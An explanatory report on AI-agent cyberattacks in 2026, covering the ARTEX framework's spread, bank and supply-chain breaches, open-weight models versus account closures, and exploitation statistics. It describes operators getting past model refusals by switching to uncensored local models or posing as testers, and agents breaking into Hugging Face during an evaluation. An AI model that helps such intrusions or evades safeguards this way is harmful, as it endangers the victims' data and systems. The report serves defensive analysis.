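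Investigators rarely have records from both the attacker's and the victim's servers, and they would need both to establish how autonomously the agent acted and how much damage the attack did. Files from an attacker's server can show what a person asked for and how the agent responded, but the agent's reports of success may be exaggerated. A victim's servers show what the attacker did, but not whether a person or a model selected those actions.

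### Noise and failure

Greater autonomy doesn't always make an attack more effective. BOSSAI's agents missed potentially valuable targets partly because their operator had told them not to ask questions. The telecom agent's operator checked in from time to time and could redirect it with a few words. A little human attention may therefore make an attack much more effective, although the telecom agent's better model could also explain much of the difference.

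Agents can also be easy to notice. In late October and early November 2026, one running on CAIRN spent two weeks trying to break into Perplexity, an AI search company. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes and used more than 40 disposable accounts. Perplexity's agent product flagged the activity, and the company says the attacker gained no access to internal services or private customer data. Perplexity has an interest in this version of events because it promotes the company's defenses and its product.

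The attacker in that case wanted cloud credentials for accessing two of the newest leading models. Related attacks yielded cloud credentials at two other companies, so the same noisy method apparently worked there too. An agent that fails at one company can try the next with little extra effort, and its operator doesn't get tired or bored.

Much of what agents produce doesn't work. After the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Newsweek that attackers were still mostly targeting known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale". A system that produces many broken exploits can still be dangerous if it finds a working one before the victim installs the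 fix.

Some failures expose the attacker. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a China-based attacker who had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes, an open-source agent framework. The agent accidentally published its own working folder on the internet. According to Breached.Company, researchers discovered the operation through this folder, which contained the attacker's API keys, target lists and logs.

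Researchers also learned about exploit_agent and the telecom attack from servers or folders that the operators had left exposed. The best-documented attacks therefore come disproportionately from careless operators, and may make agents look less effective than they are when careful operators run them.

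## How did one free attack framework spread in 2026?

ARTEX, the framework that the internet provider's attacker switched to, started as a free tool for security testers. Its short history is unusually well documented, partly because two of the attackers who used it left files exposed on their servers.

### From contest winner to bank breaches

A Chinese developer who publishes as Autumn-27 released the attack framework ARTEX on GitHub on July 26, 2026, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Like many such frameworks, it divides the work among several agents that share a record of what they find, and the operator must supply the model.

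ARTEX won a security-testing contest held by the Chinese technology company Baidu in September, according to research by the cloud security company Wiz described in IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026). The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers were already using it by August.

The first attacks publicly tied to ARTEX hit South Korean financial companies and came to light on September 30. Police opened an investigation into attacks on seven firms on October 6, while Reuters counted at least nine targets, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*. The FBI later estimated that the attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000 and Shinhan Bank 25,000, which together make up nearly all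 of that total. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. Shinhan's exposed data included customers' phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, which would help a scammer pose as a lender.

On October 7 the security company CrowdStrike published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that CrowdStrike had linked the attacks to a single internet address. The server at that address was running ARTEX, and an open folder on it held Chinese-language instructions for a model to follow during penetration testing. Those instructions led CrowdStrike to a second server, in Hong Kong, which held ARTEX's settings and records of the attacker's Claude Code sessions.

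The targets in those records matched ones already in the news. This is strong evidence that the attacker used ARTEX in the campaign, but weaker evidence about any particular bank. CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many organizations the attacker broke into. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the authorities had found 33 internet addresses involved in the hacks. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese. It found personal details in the chat records but could not firmly connect them to the attacker.

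### The withdrawal and the attacks that followed

In a response dated October 8, the developer said that ARTEX was meant for learning, research and authorized testing, denied any connection to the attacks, and said that the project would receive no more updates and become closed source. The GitHub page disappeared at about the same time. GitHub shows the same message for deleted and private projects, so the developer may still have the code.

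Many other people also had ARTEX. Any GitHub user can copy a public project with one click, which creates a "fork", and ARTEX's open-source license allows anyone to change and redistribute the code. Wiz reported more than 12,000 forks by October 8. That is hard to reconcile with Censys's estimate of 1,500 to 2,000 stars, since people usually star a project far more often than they fork it. Automated accounts may have made many of the forks, or one of the numbers may be wrong. But even 1,200 copies would be far too many for the author to take back.

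Storm-0940, a hacking group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, had been using ARTEX since at least September. On October 21, Microsoft described the group's attacks in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). Over four days ending on October 14, the group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organizations. It failed more than 151,000 times and did not get in, according to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*.

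The next day the attackers targeted ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computer systems. Customers had given its cloud backup application access to their Microsoft 365 accounts. The attackers took over the application's identity and used it to enter some of those customers' systems.

Microsoft runs the cloud service involved, so it could see the logins and later changes from the victims' side. The security company Huntress had its own data on the attack and reported in *AI, Scripts, Operator* that the activity was consistent with Microsoft's account of a person steering scripted tools. This gives that account some support, but CrowdStrike had firmer evidence in the South Korean case because it found ARTEX on the attacker's own server.

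Microsoft's most quoted finding is that ARTEX let the group "reach" over 2,250 tenants while trying 2,900 logins a minute. A tenant is one organization's separate area in Microsoft's cloud. The finding seems to combine two operations, because Kapko reports that 2,900 a minute was the peak rate of failed password guessing against eight organizations. "Reach" is also vague, and Microsoft did not say how many customers the group compromised. It noted that a successful login does not prove that anyone took data. The FBI nevertheless wrote in its alert that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants.

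The confirmed damage was still serious. Microsoft wrote that most of the group's targeting failed, but that it gained lasting, privileged access at many organizations (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). In several cases, this took less than three hours from first contact.

On October 17, nine days after the withdrawal, CrowdStrike saw attacks begin from another ARTEX server, which it attributed to Vapor Panda, a group it links to China. The campaign targeted more than 200 organizations, and activity from this server reached at least 14 countries in 11 days. The server exposed its files from time to time, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target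 Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of the targets, or less than 5%. However, CrowdStrike described extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 could be the same group. Both have been active since 2021 and targeted governments, defense organizations and chip companies in the same weeks. Eight days before CrowdStrike's report appeared, Microsoft wrote that it knew of no other name for Storm-0940. If they are the same, the two reports describe one state-linked user of ARTEX instead of two, though Microsoft says that several attackers from different regions use the framework.

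### The FBI's alert

In its November 13 alert, the FBI warned that forks, archived copies and a paid edition kept ARTEX available after the developer removed the original. It also said that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex attacks on many targets. The known cases do little to support that last claim, because Storm-0940 had years of experience and nobody has established how skilled the attacker of the South Korean banks was.

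Most of the alert's detail about particular attacks comes from earlier publications by CrowdStrike, Microsoft and other organizations, so the alert is a useful compilation but does not independently confirm their findings.

The alert cites a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet in early November. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count excludes any behind a firewall. The software security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families of modified copies, some with new names or innocent-looking page titles.

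### Did the attackers run the models themselves?

In the South Korean attacks, ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for additional sessions in Claude Code, a program that can run on other companies' models. At least some of these sessions evidently did so, although headlines about the case mentioned Claude.

The FBI reports that DeepSeek's Flash models are the most common choice on attackers' ARTEX servers. They are capable enough and fairly cheap, and they showed no visible safeguards when the work looked like penetration testing. An attacker using one would have had little need for an uncensored model.

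In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, security engineer Vehent (2026) concludes from these choices that account closures no longer work as a control and that organizations should concentrate on their own defenses. Vehent points out that nearly every success against AI misuse since 2024 came from a company closing accounts on a model it hosted. This works only "while the attacker chooses to be a customer", because an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately has no account to close.

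The argument is sound for attackers who run their own models, but the attacker who targeted South Korean banks probably didn't. CrowdStrike concluded that this person likely reached DeepSeek, the main model used, through a reseller of API access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). That finding doesn't cover GLM-5.3 or Grok 4.6.

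The evidence on Vapor Panda is less direct. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that the group used DeepSeek and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike did not identify, and that in one intrusion its agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone. A rented server could process that much text, but if the group paid a host by the token, the host would have a record of a very large bill.

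In the South Korean case, someone could probably have closed an account, but who could have done so depends on how the reseller operated. If it forwarded requests to DeepSeek, DeepSeek could have cut off the reseller and, with it, all the reseller's other customers. If it ran a downloaded copy of the model, only the reseller or the company that rented it servers could have cut off access. A reseller that sells cheap, anonymous access may have little interest in doing that.

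Vehent's two other examples also give the argument mixed support. UNC6508, the espionage group that Google suspected of running models inside its victims' clouds, fits it well. The LameHug malware does not, because Hugging Face hosted the open-weight model it used and could cut off its access.

Open weights still make account closures easier to get around. An attacker who loses access to DeepSeek can go to any other company that hosts the same weights or, failing that, rent a server and run them, whereas access to a closed model has to come through its developer or a partner or reseller that depends on the developer. Closing the account would interrupt an attack in progress, which matters when the whole intrusion takes three hours, but the attacker could soon be using the model again. Attackers who choose hosted access because it is more convenient can still have their accounts closed.

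### Why familiar weaknesses were enough

None of this required the strongest models, because many of the weaknesses were old. At one South Korean bank, the attacker got in through a service that let brokers check the progress of loan applications, and at another through a system that supported employees working on their phones. Vehent says both failed to check whether a user was allowed to access a particular record, a flaw that security testers have been reporting for 20 years.

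Logging in to a website establishes who someone is, but the website must also check whether that person may see each record they request. Suppose a library's website lets members view their loans and uses a membership number in the request to decide whose loans to show. If the server doesn't check that the number belongs to the person who is logged in, any member can read everyone else's loans by changing the number.

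The ConnectWise attack exploited an approval that customers had granted long before. They had approved the backup application once, with broad permissions, and it could then enter their systems without a person logging in. Anyone who controlled the application's identity had the same permissions. Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, describes such attackers as logging in instead of breaking in.

Flaws like these often survive because looking for them is tedious. A large bank may have hundreds of minor websites, supplier portals and half-forgotten employee applications, and a human intruder will probably try only a few. An agent can work through them all, and the FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems.

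Such attacks are also hard to recognize. A request for one customer's loan status is normal, and in South Korea the requests came from dozens of addresses in several countries. They stood out only in combination, for example when one session accessed the records of far too many customers. The FBI says ARTEX produces a lot of noisy traffic that may set off alarms, but defenders may have too little time to respond before the tool finishes.

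### What the withdrawal changed

The attacks after October 8 don't establish that new users could still get ARTEX after its withdrawal, because Storm-0940 already had it in September and Vapor Panda may have downloaded it before the original disappeared. The forks are better evidence of continued access. One is advertised as continuously maintained, so the end of official updates did not leave users with software that would slowly stop working. A single count of 1,600 control panels can't show whether use was rising or falling, and the withdrawal may have put off some casual users.

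Withdrawing ARTEX earlier would have left fewer copies, but the developer had no public reason to do so. The tool had been available for more than nine weeks when the bank breaches came to light. Other developers of testing tools are likely to face the same problem, because attackers usually need time to adopt a tool and investigators need more time to identify it. By then, anyone who wanted a copy has probably made one. ARTEX is also easier to copy than a modified model because it doesn't include a huge file of weights.

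The withdrawal did change whom new users had to trust, because they now had to choose among strangers' versions. On November 6 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reported that one of these, a ready-to-run copy on a public software registry, contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of any computer running it, whether the user was a criminal or a company testing its own network. The copy had been downloaded about 9,000 times, though some of those downloads may have come from automated systems or from before the withdrawal. In early November, 62 ARTEX installations visible on the internet were running this copy. The group found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

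## How much harm has this caused so far?

Attackers using ARTEX took personal information on about 67,000 people in South Korea, and BOSSAI's operator stole medical data, so some harm is certain. It is much harder to establish how much AI has added to the total, because hackers were stealing this kind of data long before language models could write code.

Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools allow. Estimating it requires asking what would have happened without the technology. At two of the South Korean banks, the attacker used a kind of flaw that has been known for a long time. A patient intruder without AI could have found it, but might not have looked, and would probably have reached fewer banks in the same few weeks.

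### What would count as evidence

If AI were making hacking much more harmful, we would expect more attacks, more victims, larger losses, or more successes by attackers with little skill. Governments partly track the first three. Losses from online crime reported to the FBI's complaint center reached $16.6 billion in 2024, a third more than in 2023. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before.

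Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. Fraud, especially fake investments, makes up most of the FBI's total, and victims who report a loss rarely know what software the thief used. Both figures were also rising quickly before ARTEX and the strongest open-weight models existed, so any rise in 2026 has to be compared with that earlier growth.

Attackers' skill is even harder to track, because investigators can rarely identify an attacker or find out what that person could do before using AI.

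Security researchers more often count software flaws. Most publicly reported flaws receive a number in a shared catalog called CVE, and several organizations list the ones that attackers have used. These counts are published often, but they measure harm only indirectly, because one flaw might let attackers into thousands of networks and another into a single one.

### What investigators can't see

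When people run a model on their own hardware, no AI company has a record of their requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group bases its reports on break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigates, on misuse of Gemini, and on its own research. If a criminal ran GLM on a rented server, Google would probably learn of it only if a victim called in Mandiant or a researcher came across the server. Google found exploit_agent because a researcher came across the server. Anthropic and OpenAI have a similar problem with any model that isn't theirs.

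Even a detailed record of a flaw may not show whether AI helped find it. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that CVE records have no standard label for flaws that AI discovered. Cloud companies also often fix such flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number.

These gaps hide some of AI's effect, but commercial interests can also lead people to overstate it. Most of the available figures come from companies that sell security products or AI models. Criminals exaggerate too, because they can charge more for an AI they advertise as unstoppable.

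MIT withdrew *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at MIT Sloan and the security company Safe Security, after security experts, including Kevin Beaumont, criticized its evidence. The paper covered more than 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed about 80% of the attacks in 2024 to groups that used AI, but the experts objected that it gave little evidence that the groups used AI at all. Even if the figure were correct, it would not mean that AI contributed to 80% of the attacks, since a group might use a chatbot only to translate its ransom notes.

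Counts of advertisements are also a weak measure of harm. The security company Halcyon searched 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five underground markets for posts about AI crime tools, and found 38 in December and 1,486 in February (Muncaster, 2026, in *Infosecurity Europe*). Demand is unlikely to have grown 39-fold in two months. Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser explained that sellers use several channels at once to survive bans, so one tool can account for many posts. The figures are decent evidence that sellers were promoting AI heavily in early 2026, but they don't show how many people bought the tools or attacked anyone with them.

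### The case that the effect is modest

Forum posts from early 2026 suggest that many criminals wanted to use AI but were still learning how. Sophos found members asking one another how to access and set up a model. Since January, more of them had also been advertising for specialists, including "prompt engineers", to use AI for them. Only a limited number had added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people, and some told others to rely on their own skills instead.

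In June, Rapid7 concluded that attackers were using AI to write phishing emails, correct code, forge documents, translate messages to victims and sort through stolen data, but were not adopting fully autonomous hacking as expected. These uses are gradual improvements to familiar crimes. They save time, and some could make an attack more damaging. For example, an extortionist who can quickly find the most embarrassing files in a large collection is in a stronger position to demand money.

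Academic studies of underground markets also found little trade in specialized AI. Dark LLM services made up about 0.2% of the listings that Lin, Liao and colleagues collected in 2022 and 2023. Lin, Li and colleagues later found about the same share for uncensored models, although the two teams searched different markets.

However, forums are a biased sample. Sophos accepts that some attackers may be experimenting quietly, and a state-backed group like Storm-0940 has no reason to ask strangers for advice. The evidence is also dated. The forum posts Sophos examined run to April and Rapid7 published in June, so both predate the extortion operation that Sysdig described, the release of ARTEX and the discovery of exploit_agent. Even if Rapid7's conclusion was right about the spring of 2026, it may have been out of date by the autumn.

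### The jump in zero-days

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it, so victims have no fix to install. Finding one usually takes considerable skill, so a sudden increase could be a sign that AI is giving attackers new abilities. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, according to the November report in which it announced that autonomous attacks had crossed a threshold. Otto compares that count with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025.

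Comparing August's 22 zero-days with 11 a month understates the increase, because 11 is the average for January to August and so already includes August (*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, Woollacott, 2026). Eight months at 11 a month makes about 88 zero-days. Subtracting August's 22 leaves 66 over seven months, or about 9.4 a month. On these figures, the rate was only a little higher than in 2025 until August, when it more than doubled.

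Attackers often combine several flaws in one operation, so investigators who uncover that operation may add several zero-days to the count at once. This makes a month with 22 or more zero-days likelier than it would be if they turned up independently at an average of 9.4 a month, in which case it would happen only about once in 3,000 months. One unusual month is not enough to establish a new trend.

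*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The 2026 total had reached about 88 by the end of August. At 9.4 to 11 more a month, it would reach about 126 to 132 by the end of the year, which is 26% to 32% above the 2023 record.

It is also unclear how many of these zero-days involved AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the company's first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first. exploit_agent doesn't help explain the zero-days, because it worked from published security fixes, which address flaws the software's maker already knows about.

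Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to faster use of serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). They recorded 127 exploited flaws of all kinds in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase of about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6 a month. If the totals include zero-days, zero-days account for about three of the seven extra flaws a month and flaws that were already public for the other four.

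The increase was much steeper for the flaws that Google considers high-risk, which attackers can exploit reliably and often on a large scale. Attackers exploited 28 of them in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, four times the 2025 monthly rate. They also had more to choose from, since the number of high-risk flaws published each month rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Google says it is possible that attackers are using AI to study fixes and announcements and quickly turn them into exploits.

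### What a constant share of a doubled total implies

Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, when VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws and attacks on them, counted 100,222. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%.

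A steady 1.4% can sound reassuring, but the total it applies to has doubled. Using CVE.ICU's counts for both years gives:

2025: 48,150 × 0.014 ≈ 670 exploited flaws

2026, to November 14: 97,664 × 0.014 ≈ 1,370 exploited flaws

If the share is constant, attackers have already exploited about 700 more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, with almost seven weeks of the year left, and the monthly rate is about 2.3 times as high. The final share for 2026 could be higher than 1.4%, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

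Other counts rose more slowly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that it has confirmed attackers are using. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reports that additions to this list rose 37% in a year when published flaws rose 105%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third (1.37 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 0.67). KBY Technologies' more recent *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to the list by November 27, against 224 in 2025.

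| Source | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelißen | All published flaws | 48,150 | 97,664 by November 14 | 2.3 times as high |
| Cornelißen, using VulnCheck's 1.4% | Exploited flaws, by calculation | About 670 | About 1,370 by November 14 | 2.3 times as high |
| Markovic | Exploited flaws that Google recorded | 127 | 141 by the end of August | Up about 67% |
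| Markovic | Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk | 28 | 75 by the end of August | 4 times as high |
| Woollacott | Exploited zero-days that Google recorded | 8 a month | 11 a month to August | Up about 38% |
| KBY Technologies | Additions to CISA's list | 224 | 324 by November 27 | Up at least 45% |

Every count of exploited flaws in the table rose, but the size of the increase varies by source. Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026, about a sixth of VulnCheck's share. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several lists, shows 674 newly listed flaws in the first eight months of the year, nearly five times as many as Google recorded.

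Zero Day Clock advises against dividing exploited flaws by published ones. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws even if attackers do nothing differently. The lists of exploited flaws also record when someone added a flaw, which may be long after attackers began using it. The calculation from VulnCheck's 1.4% is therefore rougher than the direct counts, most of which point to an increase of about 40% to 70%.

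Official lists can also miss attacks. In November 2026, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free system for storing patients' health records, in seven countries. In 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, and the first came the day after VulnCheck published details of many of the flaws. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, found none of the eight on CISA's list. VulnCheck sells early warnings of this kind, so it benefits from showing that CISA's list is incomplete. All the attacks came from 12 internet addresses, so a handful of people could have been responsible.

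More exploited flaws don't necessarily mean more victims, because attackers may use a greater variety of flaws without breaking into more organizations. To tell whether the number of victims has also grown, researchers would need counts of break-ins, which companies often don't disclose.

### AI on the researchers' side

AI could have caused some of the rise in exploitation even if the attackers never used it. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers believes AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the growth in published flaws. Researchers and companies do much of that searching to get the flaws fixed. Once they publish a flaw, attackers can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

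Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of its announcement, and five more groups followed within a week. They stole data and installed remote-control and cryptocurrency-mining software. The attackers may have used AI to write their exploits, or they may have written them by hand from the announcement.

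Such cases seem to be rare so far. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had seen attackers exploit only 1% of the flaws AI had discovered, slightly less than the 1.4% for flaws in general. Microsoft's monthly releases show a similar pattern. According to Hinton, the company published an average of about 100 flaws a month before June. Attackers had already exploited three of the 975 it published in September and one of the 1,415 it published in October.

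### Are less skilled attackers succeeding?

*CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether AI helps people hack, including novices. Sixty-two Meta employees, some of them security specialists and others not, attacked a simulated network with and without help from Llama 3 405B, then Meta's largest open-weight model. The model made no statistically significant difference for either group.

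That result is a poor guide to 2026 because the participants used the model as a chatbot, so they still had to understand its advice and carry it out themselves. An agent running on Kimi K3.1 Pro can sometimes complete an attack on a small company network on its own, which leaves much less for the novice to do. But AISI tested the agent without human defenders, and a person still has to set it up, choose a target and notice when it is wasting time.

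The 2026 cases don't settle the question either. The known ARTEX attacks do little to support the FBI's warning about unskilled users. BOSSAI's operator used weak local models to break into several organizations, but must have had enough skill to build a team of 12 agents.

The number of public exploits is an unreliable measure of harm, because anyone can post a project on GitHub and call it an exploit. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and related write-ups by mid-August 2026, a pace about 40% faster than in 2025. Peterson (2026) explains in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that the most common reason they reject a GitHub project is that it contains no exploit code. Many of these projects are polished AI-written descriptions or empty placeholders, and fake exploits now commonly appear after a prominent flaw becomes public. AI has made it easier to publish something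 that looks like an exploit, and someone without the skill to test it may not realize it is fake.

### How much comes from models outside company control

None of these counts separates attacks by the model the attacker used or where it ran. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 85 expected at the 2025 rate. Attackers' use of AI could explain some of the extra 56, but so could the larger number of published flaws, better detection, or ordinary variation from year to year. Uncensored and locally run models could account for only part of any increase due to AI.

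These tools probably play a small part in everyday crime. Ordinary chatbots can translate a letter or summarize a folder of documents, and they have little reason to refuse if the user doesn't mention a crime. Rapid7 points out that going through stolen data takes a capable model, but the model doesn't have to be built for criminals. Kaiser found that jailbroken and stolen AI services made up most of what underground sellers offered, with stolen ChatGPT accounts starting at 10 cents. Someone who buys such an account is using a mainstream model, and the company that runs it can still close the account.

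Open-weight models have a larger role in documented agent attacks. DeepSeek's models performed most of the tasks in the South Korean bank attacks and the European telecom intrusion, and exploit_agent combined leading models with local ones. But the South Korean attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so an attack that relies on an open-weight model may not involve running it locally.

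There is less evidence that refusal removal has caused harm. BOSSAI is the clearest documented example of an attack whose operator turned to models with their refusals removed, and those models were less effective than the ones that had refused. Attackers who ran ARTEX on DeepSeek's Flash models had little need to remove refusals.

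## Do freely available models help defenders or attackers more?

Defenders also use open-weight models, and some need models that won't refuse. Malware analysts and penetration testers make requests that look much like a criminal's, so a refusal can stop them halfway through a job.

Evidence from a break-in is also often confidential. It may contain customers' records and working passwords, which the victim may not be free to send to an outside AI company. De Gregorio, who worries about the misuse of open-weight models, says they also let researchers and smaller organizations build on advanced technology without a large initial investment.

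### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face ran into the first two problems in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during an evaluation and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

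Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials left the company's systems.

Those are reasons to use an open-weight model, but Hugging Face did not explain why it chose GLM-5.2 in particular. It most likely chose the model for its ability. GLM-5.2 was among the strongest open-weight models for hacking tasks at the time, and in CAISI's tests it never refused exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose.

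The incident is better evidence for open models than for refusal removal, because Hugging Face used Z.ai's own release, not an uncensored version. Hugging Face did not know at first what had powered the attack, but it turned out to be OpenAI's closed models, so the incident is not an example of an open model helping an attacker.

Hugging Face has an interest in the lesson because its business is distributing open models, though it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It also has more computing power than most victims. A small clinic that wanted to run GLM-5.2 would probably have to rent a server, which would put its evidence on another company's machines.

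### Why attackers may gain more

AI agents that can keep trying at little cost help attackers most against organizations that don't monitor their systems for intruders. An old argument for restricting models is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a bank has 200 web applications and an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into each, it has about an 87% chance of breaking into at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). But if the intruder then needs 20 steps to reach anything valuable, and each has a 5% chance of alerting the bank, the bank has a 64% chance of noticing (1 − 0.95²⁰).

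Another argument is that a company can update a hosted model to make it safer for every user at once, while attackers who have an open-weight model will keep the old version.

Mistakes also matter less to attackers than to defenders. An attacker whose agent writes nine broken exploits and one that works has lost only a little money, while a software company that publishes nine broken fixes has harmed its customers. This matters because AI seems unreliable at fixing complicated flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious ones. Few patches met their standard for success, which was to close every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers chose complex flaws, so AI may do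 better on ordinary ones.

### Applying the marginal-risk test

These arguments apply to hacking with any kind of AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for what open models add. An assessor describes a specific threat, then asks how much of it existed without open models and which defenses already worked against it. The assessor next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models and older tools such as search engines. The last steps are to consider how easily defenders could adapt and to state the assumptions behind the answer.

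AI has made phishing in a foreign language cheaper, but open models add little to the risk of any one email. Criminals already had translators and translation software, and an ordinary hosted chatbot will also write a convincing message about an overdue invoice. Companies' existing defenses, such as email filters and second login checks, still apply. Open models could add more risk if they let criminals send far more messages, or tailor messages to each victim, without a chatbot provider noticing the pattern.

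Open weights made a visible difference for BOSSAI's operator, a lone attacker who ran intrusions against hundreds of organizations and adapted to each one, at least crudely. Automated scanners could already probe that many networks, and a skilled team could adapt to a few, but one person could hardly do both. The operator managed it only after replacing the commercial models that refused with uncensored local ones.

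Some risk would still remain without open models. The spies Anthropic caught in 2025 got similar help from Claude, a closed model, by posing as security testers, and BOSSAI's operator might have done the same. Open models clearly add more risk here than they do for phishing, but one well-documented case isn't enough to measure how much they add.

### How long a head start lasts

If the strongest closed models stay ahead of open ones, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have comparable models. Security researchers told NPR in May that companies screening their software with closed models might still have an advantage over attackers using open ones.

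Whether the lead is long enough depends on how quickly defenders work. After a model finds a flaw, someone has to check and report it, the developers have to write a patch, and users have to install it. The latest day on which defenders can find a flaw and still close it in time is:

lag − (checking time + patching time + installation time)

SecurityPal (2026) relays Anthropic's estimate that a patch for a serious flaw takes about two weeks on average. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an *Infosecurity Magazine* headline about research by the credit rating company Moody's. If those three months are the time organizations take to install a fix, and checking and reporting the flaw take 30 days, the whole process takes 30 + 14 + 90 = 134 days. If the program updates itself within a week, the process takes at most 30 + 14 + 7 = 51 days.

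The lags in the table come from the range that researchers measured on hacking tests in 2026. A month is counted as 30 days, and day 0 is when defenders get the stronger model.

| Lag between closed and open models | Last day to find a flaw: slow installation | Last day to find a flaw: automatic updates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Already too late | Day 69 |
| 5 months | Day 16 | Day 99 |
| 7 months | Day 76 | Day 159 |

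A lead of several months is therefore useful for a browser that updates itself, but nearly useless for hospital software that someone has to update by hand. The table also overstates how well the lead protects users who update slowly, because exploit_agent and GLM-5.3 could both turn published patches into exploits. Once a fix is public, attackers no longer need a model that could have found the flaw.

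### What happened in Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest public attempt to use such a lead. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the organizations had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic itself also searches open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers, the often unpaid programmers who look after each project.

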